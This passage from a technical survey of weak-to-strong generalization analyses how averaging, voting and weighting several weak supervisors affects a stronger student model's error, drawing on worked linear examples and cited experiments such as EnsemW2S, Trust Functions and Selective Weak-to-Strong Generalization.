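With the first pair, both separate students are u + z, so their spread is zero. With the second, they are u + z and u − z, and their spread of 1 cancels their mean error of 1. The relevant correlation is between the errors the students inherit, and it is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. The identity is only a guide when fine-tuning a whole network, because that process is not linear in the labels.

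Supervisors trained on separate labelled samples have independent errors from label noise, so averaging them reduces the part of this noise that the student inherits. In the variance formula of Dong and colleagues, a supervisor with 200 features and 401 labelled examples has a variance of 0.01. Averaging two such supervisors halves this to 0.005 and also halves the student's variance. But one supervisor trained on all 802 examples would have a variance of 0.0033. In this linear setting, splitting a fixed set of labels among several supervisors is worse than training one supervisor on all of them, so averaging is useful mainly when the supervisors already exist or their data cannot be combined.

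### A supervisor drawn at random

Xu and colleagues use the same kind of averaging to analyse a student with only one supervisor. They treat the supervisor as a random draw. The "posterior mean" supervisor m is the average of all supervisors that could have led to a given student s, each weighted by its probability given s.

To see how m enters, expand the supervisor's error around the student:

E[(g − f)²] = E[(g − s)²] + E[(s − f)²] + 2E[(g − s)(s − f)].

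Here E averages over inputs and over random draws of the supervisor and student. Once we fix the student, only g still varies in the last term, so we can replace g by its average m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of that term, which gives

E[(s − f)²] ≤ E[(g − f)²] − E[(s − g)²] + 2√E[(s − m)²] √E[(s − f)²].

This is the earlier misfit inequality plus an explicit residual. It holds even if the student class is not convex and does not contain the target. If s = m, the residual is zero and the expected gain equals the expected misfit.

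The inequality places a useful limit on the student's error only if the supervisor varies. If there is just one possible supervisor, then m = g, and the inequality reduces to the triangle inequality, which holds for any three functions.

The two pairs of supervisors show that matching the posterior mean is sufficient for the gain to equal the misfit, but not necessary. Suppose the student's supervisor is chosen at random from a pair. With the first pair, the student is u + z either way, which is also the average of the two supervisors. The residual is therefore zero, and the inequality correctly gives a student error of 5 − 4 = 1. With the second pair, the supervisor can be identified from the student, so m = g and the residual is 4. The inequality then only bounds the error at 5, although the true error is still 1.

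The condition also replaces realizability with the requirement that the student can represent what its possible supervisors have in common. Let the target be u + v, and let the supervisors output u + v + w and u + v − w, where w is another coin flip that the student cannot see. The posterior mean is u + v, but the student learns only u, dropping the correct component v along with the supervisors' accidental error w. The misfit and the residual are both 2, so the student gains nothing.

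Xu and colleagues prove that the residual can vanish in an example with ridge regression. The supervisor is a linear function of d inputs, and its coefficients are random with variance B. The student fits n pseudolabels using a large number of random features. As d grows, n/d approaches a constant γ₂ below 1, the number of student features grows even faster than d, and the misfit approaches

B(1 − γ₂).

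The n pseudolabels determine the supervisor's coefficients in only a share γ₂ of the directions. In the other directions, the student predicts zero, while the supervisor's coefficients still have variance B. With B = 1 and γ₂ = 0.4, the misfit is 0.6. The residual goes to zero, so the gain is also 0.6.

However, the gain comes from an unusual supervisor. The theorem assumes that the squares of the average coefficients have a bounded sum, while the squares of the random parts sum to about Bd. The average supervisor's output therefore shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows. If the target has mean square F, a randomly drawn supervisor has an error of F + B, which is worse than the error of F from always answering zero. Zeinalpour and Najafi found the same restriction for inputs that vary equally in all directions. If the average supervisor's output did not shrink to zero, the student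 would miss part of it in the directions its training data did not cover, and the residual would not vanish.

The example also qualifies the claim that larger students gain more. As the student grows, it gets closer to its posterior mean supervisor, which makes a gain easier to guarantee. But its misfit also falls towards B(1 − γ₂), so the guaranteed gain may not be larger.

### Ensembles trained on separate data

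In practice, nobody can list all the supervisors that might have produced a given student, so Xu and colleagues approximated the posterior mean with an average of several supervisors. They fine-tuned copies of one small model on separate sets of true labels, combined the copies' predictions and trained larger students on the result. GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models, and Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B. The models classified the sentiment of Amazon reviews and Twitter posts.

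They averaged the supervisors' log probabilities and rescaled the results to add up to one. With this average, the identity from the start of the section also holds for cross-entropy, with the spread measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose one supervisor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their mean cross-entropy is 0.399. The log average gives a probability of 0.75 and a cross-entropy of 0.288, so the spread is 0.111. An ordinary average would give 0.70 and a cross-entropy of 0.357. As with reversed cross-entropy, the more confident supervisor has more influence.

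On the Amazon reviews, students trained on the combined labels consistently had a lower test loss than students of single supervisors. Xu and colleagues trained many students and divided their loss into bias, the error of the students' average prediction, and variance, the spread of their predictions around that average. The combined labels lowered the loss mainly by reducing variance. But most of the loss came from bias, which averaging did little to reduce. Larger students mainly had lower bias, and they gained less from the combined labels. Size did not always help, since Qwen-14B had a higher loss than Qwen-7B.

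The variance formula predicts this for copies of one model that differ only in their training data. Averaging cannot remove the mistakes that the copies share because of their common architecture and pretraining.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the ensemble also used more true labels. On the Amazon reviews, each supervisor trained on 5,000 true labels, so an ensemble of all five would use 25,000. One supervisor trained on all 25,000 might have produced an equally good student. The experiment also does not test whether a student of one supervisor matches its posterior mean, since averaging changes the student's training labels.

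### Majority votes

Supervisors that output a single label per input can vote. With squared error, an average is never worse than its typical member. A majority vote can be. Suppose three supervisors each mislabel 20% of inputs on a task with two possible labels. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

so the vote roughly halves the error. Other patterns of overlap give very different results.

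| Overlap of the mistakes | Correlation between two supervisors' mistakes | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| No two supervisors wrong on the same input | −0.25 | 0% |
| Independent | 0 | 10.4% |
| All three wrong on the same 10%, independent elsewhere | 0.44 | 13.1% |
| Exactly two supervisors wrong on every input with a mistake | 0.375 | 30% |
| All three always wrong together | 1 | 20% |

In the fourth row, when one supervisor makes a mistake, another does too, so the vote is wrong whenever any supervisor is wrong. The pairwise correlation is lower than in the third row, but the vote makes more than twice as many errors. Pairwise correlation alone therefore does not determine how accurate a vote is.

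Averaging can remove mistakes that the student would have corrected itself. Suppose each supervisor mislabels the same topic, which makes up 4% of inputs, and makes scattered mistakes on another 16%. The scattered mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours, so the expansion constant c can be as high as 0.8. If the scattered mistakes are independent between supervisors, the vote is wrong on 11.1% of inputs, with 4% from the shared topic and 7.1% from scattered mistakes. At most 64% of the vote's mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours, so c is at most 0.64.

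If c is as high as it can be, a fully robust student at minimum disagreement has an error of α(1 − c), which is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with one supervisor and 0.111 × 0.36 = 0.04 with the vote. The vote almost halves the labels' error but leaves this student's error unchanged, as happened with the first pair of coin-flip supervisors.

If c falls further, the vote can weaken the guarantee. The table applies both versions of Lang and colleagues' correction bound, where d is again the student's disagreement with its labels.

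| Labels from | α | c | d | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Vote | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.155 | 0.145 |

The labels are twice as accurate after the vote, but the simple bound hardly changes and the tighter one gets worse. Both bounds guaranteed a gain before the vote because they were below the supervisor's error, but they no longer do because both are now above the vote's error. A fall in c like this might occur if two of the three supervisors mislabel the same topics, since the vote then passes on coherent mistakes that the third supervisor would not have made.

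### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli tested nine language models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By the variance formula, nine supervisors with this correlation reduce the error as much as 2.18 independent ones would, and even an unlimited number would reduce it less than 2.6 independent ones would.

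All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

To measure how much these shared mistakes lower accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error rates but voted independently, allowing for some items being harder than others. The table compares the accuracy predicted by the simulation with the accuracy of the actual votes. SNLI is a second dataset for the same task as MNLI, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations fits a story better, and RewardBench asks which of two responses is better.

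| Dataset | Vote of nine models | Best single model | Predicted for independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The vote was clearly worse than the best model on three of the four datasets, although a developer would need true labels to know which model is best. Using models from different companies helped little, since the correlation between errors was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation rose to 0.456. Ambiguous questions do not fully explain the overlap, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent ones on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

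These figures describe the labels, not a student trained on them. The supervisors' shared mistakes harm the student only if it copies them, and whether it does depends on how similar it is to the supervisors.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between supervisor and student. Their score compares two models' rate of agreement with the rate expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It is 0 if the rates are equal and rises as the models' mistakes overlap more. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks.

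The more similar the two models were before training, the less the student improved. The correlation was −0.85, but much of this reflects differences in accuracy between the models, and it weakened to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap. Similarity therefore predicts only about 12% of the variation in improvement that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. The study did not vary similarity while holding everything else fixed, so it cannot establish that similarity was the cause.

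The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% before this training to 82.5% after it, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors. Students trained on true labels reached 86.3%. The students trained on the supervisors' labels correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisors got right and the students trained on true labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. Some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same model also differ on individual questions.

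The same study suggests that averaging may help less when the supervisors are stronger. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two collections of difficult questions, sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, and measured similarity between models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If this pattern holds for a developer's own supervisors, improving all of them lowers each one's error but may raise the correlation ρ, in which case averaging would remove a smaller share of the remaining error.

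### Students trained on ensembles

A developer can train supervisors to make different mistakes. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this by adapting boosting, a method that trains models one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. It trained up to five copies of a small Qwen2.5 model on the same labelled questions, with more weight on the tokens that earlier copies had predicted wrongly. The copies then answered a second set of questions together by combining their probabilities for each next token, counting more accurate copies more heavily. A student with 7 billion parameters learned from these answers.

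The accuracies below are for supervisors with 3 billion parameters, tested on questions like those used in training. ARC has science questions, Quartz has questions about how one quantity affects another, and Math-mc has multiple-choice math problems.

| Dataset | One supervisor | Ensemble | Student of one supervisor | Student of the ensemble | Clean-label student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.02% | 57.04% | 56.74% | 58.70% | 59.39% |
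| Quartz | 81.25% | 85.20% | 84.95% | 88.10% | 88.78% |
| Math-mc | 61.74% | 64.00% | 62.90% | 65.00% | 65.87% |

The ensemble improved the labels by 2.3 to 4.0 points and the student by 2.0 to 3.2 points. Most of the improvement in the labels therefore reached the student, which suggests that the ensemble removed many errors the student would otherwise have copied. But the student's gain over its own supervision shrank on all three datasets, for example from 2.7 to 1.7 points on ARC.

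These students also trained on the correctly labelled questions used to train the supervisors, so their accuracies do not measure learning from flawed labels alone. A student trained only on those questions reached 56.04% on ARC, 83.47% on Quartz and 62.90% on Math-mc. On Math-mc, adding one supervisor's labels therefore gave no improvement, while adding the ensemble's labels raised accuracy by about two points.

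Having more models did not by itself produce the improvement. When Agrawal and colleagues gave five supervisors equal influence, the combined accuracy on the same three tests was at most one point above a single supervisor's with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 1.3 to 5.4 points below it with the 3-billion-parameter model. One possible reason is that boosting focuses later supervisors on difficult cases, which makes them less accurate on ordinary ones. Their individual errors could then rise by more than the extra variety among supervisors reduces the combined error.

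In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed the student's loss instead. They treated the supervisors as a small sample from a larger population whose labels vary, much as people's opinions do. The student predicts a distribution over possible label probabilities, which also expresses its uncertainty about them. In the classification experiments, three or five weak models supervised Qwen-7B on science questions. The supervisors trained on 5,000 true labels and then labelled another 5,000 questions. The baseline trained the student on a weighted sum of the ordinary losses against each supervisor's labels.

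For cross-entropy, that baseline is equivalent to training on the weighted average of the supervisors' probabilities, because the loss is linear in the labels. Cui and colleagues report that their Bayesian loss was effective in classification and text generation. Its main term equals the ordinary cross-entropy of the student's average prediction. A second term penalises confidence in answers that contradict the label, so the Bayesian loss can still produce a different student from the baseline.

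Their classification loss nevertheless depends on the supervisors only through the same weighted average. Suppose three equally weighted supervisors each give "yes" a probability of two thirds. The loss is the same as if two gave "yes" a probability of 1 and the third gave it 0, although the supervisors agree only in the first case. If all three give the same wrong answer a probability of 1, the student gets the same labels as it would if that answer were right.

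## Choosing and weighting supervisors

A developer with several supervisors can weight them differently. Li and Cai work out the best weights for a linear student when success is measured by squared error. These weights depend on the errors the student inherits, and unlabelled data can reveal those errors only in part.

### The student's error as a function of the weights

Let supervisor j output g_j = f + e_j, where f is the target and e_j is the supervisor's error. The student trains on the combined labels w₁g₁ + … + w_m g_m. The weights add up to one, because otherwise the labels would contain the target at the wrong strength. The error of the combined labels is then

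e_w = w₁e₁ + … + w_m e_m.

Squaring this and taking the average gives a term w_j w_k E[e_j e_k] for every pair of supervisors j and k. The matrix Σ has entries E[e_j e_k]. Its diagonal entries are the supervisors' mean squared errors, and its other entries measure how much two supervisors tend to err in the same direction. The labels' mean squared error is the sum of all the terms, wᵀΣw.

The rest follows the argument for a single supervisor. The student learns the projection of the labels, so it misses the target by Pe_w − Qf, and these two parts are at right angles. Let Γ be the matrix of the inherited errors, with entries E[(Pe_j)(Pe_k)], and let A = |Qf|² be the clean-label student's error. Then

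- student's error = A + wᵀΓw;
- gain = wᵀ(Σ − Γ)w − A.

The best labels come from the weights that minimise wᵀΣw, and the best student from the weights that minimise wᵀΓw.

### Why accuracy and correlation do not settle the weights

Suppose the student can represent the coin flips z and z′ but not v or v′, and A is 0.25. In each row below, two supervisors have uncorrelated errors, each with a mean square of 1, so Σ is the same in every row. Equal weights therefore always give the most accurate labels, with a mean squared error of 0.5.

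| Errors of the two supervisors | Gain with equal weights | Best weights for the student |
|---|---|---|
| z and z′ | −0.25 | ½, ½ |
| z and v | 0 | 0, 1 |
| v and v′ | 0.25 | any |

Li and Cai prove that, if there are enough dimensions inside and outside the student class, the same Σ is compatible with a student that inherits all of the labels' error, none of it, or any amount in between. For given weights w, the student's error can be anything from A to A + wᵀΣw.

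The weights that make the labels most accurate can therefore be a poor choice for the student. In one of Li and Cai's constructions, the first supervisor has a tiny inherited error and a large filtered one, and the second has the reverse. With inherited errors of 0.01 and 1, filtered errors of 9 and 0.01, and no correlation between the supervisors, three choices of weights compare as follows.

| Weights | Labels' error | Student's error above A |
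|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.90 (best labels) | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 2.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.99, 0.01 (best student) | 8.83 | 0.01 |

The student inherits about 80 times as much error with the most accurate labels as with the best weights. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number and 9 with a larger one can make this ratio arbitrarily large. But the absolute loss stays below 1 in this example, because no weighted average can inherit more error than the worse of its two supervisors.

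A developer who relies on accuracy can also make the wrong decision about adding a supervisor. Suppose the first supervisor's error is z + v and the second's is 2v. Giving the second a weight of t and the first a weight of 1 − t raises the labels' error from 2 to 2 + 2t², so any use of the second supervisor makes the labels less accurate. But the student's inherited error falls from 1 to (1 − t)², and reaches zero when the student trains only on the second supervisor's labels.

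### Why the largest gain is the wrong goal

If a developer instead picks the weights with the largest gain, the student can still have a large error, as with the coin-flip supervisors. Suppose one supervisor has an inherited error of 10 and a filtered error of 11, and another has an inherited error of 0.1 and a filtered error of 1. The gain is 11 − A with the first supervisor and only 1 − A with the second, but the first supervisor's student inherits 10 units of error, while the second's inherits 0.1.

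Maximising the gain also defeats the purpose of combining supervisors. When the weights cannot be negative, a single supervisor always reaches the maximum, because averaging tends to cancel filtered errors, which lowers the gain. If negative weights are allowed, the gain usually has no maximum, because extreme weights can increase the filtered error without limit.

### Identical data, different best weights

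The matrices Σ and Γ depend on the target, which the developer doesn't know. Li and Cai use two possible targets to show that this matters even with unlimited unlabelled data. The student can represent u and z but not v, and the two supervisors output

- g₁ = 2u + z + v;
- g₂ = −2u + z − v.

The first supervisor and both targets come from the earlier example in which the same misfit was compatible with opposite gains.

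| Target | Gain from g₁ alone | Gain from g₂ alone | Best weights | Student's error with best weights | Student's error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | −1 | 3 | 5/8, 3/8 | 2 | 2.25 |
| −½u − v | 3 | −1 | 3/8, 5/8 | 2 | 2.25 |

For the first target, g₂ has the larger gain, but its student has an error of 8.25, compared with 4.25 for g₁'s student.

If g₁ has weight t, the student learns (4t − 2)u + z. Its error is 2 + (4t − 2.5)² for the first target, which is smallest at t = 5/8, and 2 + (4t − 1.5)² for the second, which is smallest at t = 3/8. A developer who chooses 5/8 when the second target is true raises the student's error from 2 to 3.

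As before, unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two targets, so this risk remains. With b = 4t − 2, the avoidable errors for the two targets are (b − ½)² and (b + ½)². Their average is b² + ¼, so any choice of weights gives an avoidable error of at least ¼ for one of the targets. Equal weights achieve this minimum. Similarly, any rule for deciding whether g₁ offers a gain must be wrong at least half the time for one of the two targets.

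The gain and the best weights depend on different facts about the target. Expanding the squares for two students s and s′ gives

E[(s − f)²] − E[(s′ − f)²] = E[s²] − E[s′²] − 2E[f(s − s′)].

Unlabelled data are enough to determine every term on the right except the last average, which in the example depends only on E[fu]. The gain depends instead on E[f(g − s)], the target's overlap with the part of the labels that the student dropped. In the example, this overlap depends on E[fv]. If the two possible targets were ½u and −½u, the student could represent both, so the misfit would give the gain exactly. The best weights would still be 5/8 and 3/8 for one target and the reverse for the other.

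### What agreement between supervisors can reveal

When we subtract one supervisor's output from another's, the target cancels and only the difference between their errors remains. We can therefore use disagreement to learn how supervisors' errors differ, but not to detect an error they all share. If we add any function h to the target and subtract it from every supervisor's error, all the outputs stay the same. The shared error still affects the best weights because it can partly cancel or reinforce the supervisors' individual errors.

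Label models are designed to get around this with an assumption about how errors arise. They infer each supervisor's reliability from how often it agrees with the others, an idea that Dawid and Skene applied to observers' error rates in 1979. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) applied it to short programs that label some inputs and abstain on others. Its basic model assumes that the programs' errors are independent given the true class.

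Three supervisors that label every input show how this works. Suppose they are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs in each of two classes. If their mistakes are independent, the first agrees with the second on 74% of inputs and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. Write c for twice a supervisor's accuracy minus one, and p for twice a pair's agreement rate minus one. Independence implies that each p is the product of the two supervisors' values of c, so

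c₁² = p₁₂p₁₃ / p₂₃ = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

If we assume that the first supervisor does better than chance, c₁ is 0.8 and the supervisor's accuracy is 90%. We found this without using any true labels.

Now suppose that all three supervisors are 80% accurate but the first two always give the same answer. The same formula estimates that the first two are 100% accurate and the third is 68% accurate, because it counts agreement as evidence of accuracy even when the supervisors agree on a wrong answer.

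Ratner and colleagues let users declare dependencies between labeling programs, for example that two programs are similar or that one corrects another. According to *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017), the common assumption was still that the programs were independent, and richer models required users to specify the dependencies themselves.

Ratner and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of programs, their method learns from unlabelled data about as fast as ordinary training learns from labelled data. Their proof assumes that the student's features add no information about the true class beyond what the programs' labels provide. This assumption excludes the main case of interest in weak-to-strong generalization, in which a student's features help it recognise wrong labels.

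### Independence after filtering

Li and Cai identify a different independence condition that helps in choosing weights. Write each supervisor as g_j = a_j f + ε_j, where a_j is the strength at which it reproduces the target. A standard label model for numerical outputs would require the errors ε_j to be uncorrelated with each other and with the target. The student-relative condition is instead

E[ε_j s_k] = 0 for every two different supervisors j and k,

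where s_k is the student trained on supervisor k. An error must be uncorrelated with what the student learns from the *other* supervisors.

The standard condition, that the supervisors' errors are uncorrelated, does not ensure that their students inherit different errors. Suppose the target is u and two supervisors output u + z + v and u + z − v. Their errors, z + v and z − v, are uncorrelated because the contributions of z and v to the correlation cancel. Filtering removes v, so a student of either supervisor learns u + z and inherits the same error, z.

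If the student-relative condition holds for at least three supervisors, and every student has some correlation with the target, unlabelled data provide everything needed to calculate the weights except the overall scale of the target. They cannot provide the scale because doubling f and halving every a_j changes no output. The developer can estimate the scale from a few clean labels. The condition does not determine whether the student beats its labels, and the developer cannot verify the condition from unlabelled data.

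### The price in clean labels

Without such an assumption, a developer has to estimate the missing averages from clean labels. In the example with two possible targets, E[fu] is ½ or −½, and the developer can estimate it by multiplying each clean label by the value of u for that input and averaging the results. If the labels are noise-free and the weights may be negative, the student's expected avoidable error is 1/n with n clean labels. With more than four labels, the student therefore does better on average than it would with equal weights.

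Li and Cai call the avoidable error *regret*: the student's error minus the lowest error that any weighting of the same supervisors would give it. They prove that clean labels can reduce the expected regret to at most

v²d / n.

Here d is the number of independent differences between the m candidate students that other information does not resolve, so d is at most m − 1. The value v² bounds the label noise plus the squared part of the target that the developer's prior estimate does not explain. When that squared part is at most the noise variance σ², the regret is of order σ²d/n, and no method can achieve a better order in the worst case if weights may be negative.

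With five supervisors, σ² = 1 and 400 clean labels, σ²d/n is 0.01, regardless of how many features the student uses. By contrast, fitting a student with 1,000 features directly to clean labels by ordinary least squares would take well over 1,000 labels.

Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce d further. If each supervisor is the least-squares fit to the target on known features, their outputs determine the target except for the part that all of them miss. A direction that overlaps only slightly with this part then adds only a fraction to d. Even so, this knowledge may not be enough to show which supervisor to use. Suppose the target is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. A supervisor with only the feature u learns u in both cases, and one with only v learns v. For a student whose single feature is u − v + 2z, using only the first supervisor is best if the target is u + v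 + 2z, and using only the second is best if it is u + v − 2z.

Two further costs matter in practice. Clean labels drawn at random can miss rare inputs: if the supervisors differ only on a topic that makes up 1% of inputs, a sample of 100 contains no example of it 37% of the time. And with enough clean labels, the supervisors may no longer be worth using. Li and Cai estimate that the advantage of choosing between supervisors ends at about

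n = σ²(D − d) / R,

where D is the effective number of dimensions the target occupies in the student's features and R is the best combination's remaining inherited error. With σ² = 1, D = 50, d = 4 and R = 0.1, this is about 460 labels. Beyond that, training on the clean labels alone works better than only using them to set the weights.

### Synthetic checks

Li and Cai tested the theory on artificial data. With two, four and eight unresolved directions, regret times n/σ² was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65, close to the exact predictions of 2.16, 4.31 and 8.63.

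When the decisions about which supervisors offer a gain all depended on the same unknown average, about 100 to 110 clean labels kept the chance of getting the sign of any gain wrong at 10%, whether there were two supervisors or 256. When each decision depended on its own unknown average, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256.

The earlier rank correlations between supervisor and student accuracy, 0.70 and 0.34, each came from 2,000 sets of ten supervisors. The lower figure came from the sets with structured errors, where the share of error the student inherited varied widely between supervisors. Li and Cai chose how much it varied, so 0.34 is an example of what can happen, not an estimate of how often it does.

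The theory covers squared error and one linear student that treats every set of labels the same way. Fine-tuning a whole network or adjusting the regularization separately for each mixture of labels breaks this assumption. Li and Cai did not test their weights on language models.

### Selecting labels instead of supervisors

A fixed weight applies equally to a supervisor's good and bad labels. Two recent methods for language models evaluate each label separately, using clean labels from other data.

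*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether a supervisor's answer is correct. The network takes as input the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of the answer, which may contain signs of an error that the answer does not show. For general-knowledge questions, the network trained on the labelled dataset MMLU and then scored answers on five other datasets. The student trained only on the highest-scoring answers.

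The table shows average accuracy on those five datasets for the largest student in each model family. Every method used the same number of training examples.

| Supervisor and student | Random selection | Two supervisors agree | Trust function | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B and 13B | 74.7% | 76.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 86.0% | 85.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

With the trust function, results were statistically indistinguishable from training on clean labels in five of eight model pairs and better in one. Selecting answers on which two supervisors agreed did worse than the trust function in all eight pairs, and worse than random selection for the three largest Qwen3 students. Frequent agreement on wrong answers could explain this, though Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not isolate that cause.

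On mathematics problems, the students recovered 89% to 92.5% of the improvement that an untrained student gained from clean labels. This measure differs from the performance gap recovered, which uses the supervisor's accuracy as its baseline. On chess puzzles, where the trust function learned from labelled puzzles of the same kind, students outperformed those trained on clean labels in four of eight cases. But the larger OLMo2 students recovered only 76% to 78% of the improvement.

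Much of the advantage in chess came from which puzzles the method kept. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 student solved 44.1% of test puzzles after training on the selected moves, 43.6% after training on correct moves for the same puzzles, and 39.9% after training on correct moves for randomly chosen puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but matching their difficulty alone did not help the larger students. The student's lead over one trained on correct moves for random puzzles therefore does not mean that flawed labels are better than correct ones.

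The method needs a labelled dataset with the same task format, and its scores became less reliable when the format changed. It also needs access to the supervisor's activations, so it can't be applied to human supervisors. A small set of clean labels from the target task can help set the threshold. In one test, a threshold chosen to keep wrong labels below 10% retained 16.1% of the examples.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) examine the student's knowledge instead. They train a classifier, built into the student, to predict whether the student already knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer replaces the supervisor's label. The method shifts the remaining labels slightly towards those of similar questions. The researchers train the classifier on true labels from the ARC science questions, then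 apply the method to three other datasets.

The table gives the performance gap recovered when Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B. The confidence loss is the added training term that Burns and colleagues proposed.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

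The comparison favors the selective method because it also trains on true labels from ARC. When Lang, Huang and Li added those labels without using the classifier to choose between answers, the student recovered 64.4%, 33.1% and 29.7%. The extra data therefore account for much, but not all, of the improvement.

The method also depends on how well the classifier transfers to new tasks. The researchers measured this by the probability that it ranks a question the student can answer above one it can't, where guessing gives 50%. After training on ARC, the classifier scored 89.3% on SciQ and about 79% to 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 47.7% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Training it on GSM8K raised this to 69.3%. Where the classifier transfers poorly, it could replace the supervisor's correct labels with the student's mistakes, and the developer would need clean labels from the task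 to notice.
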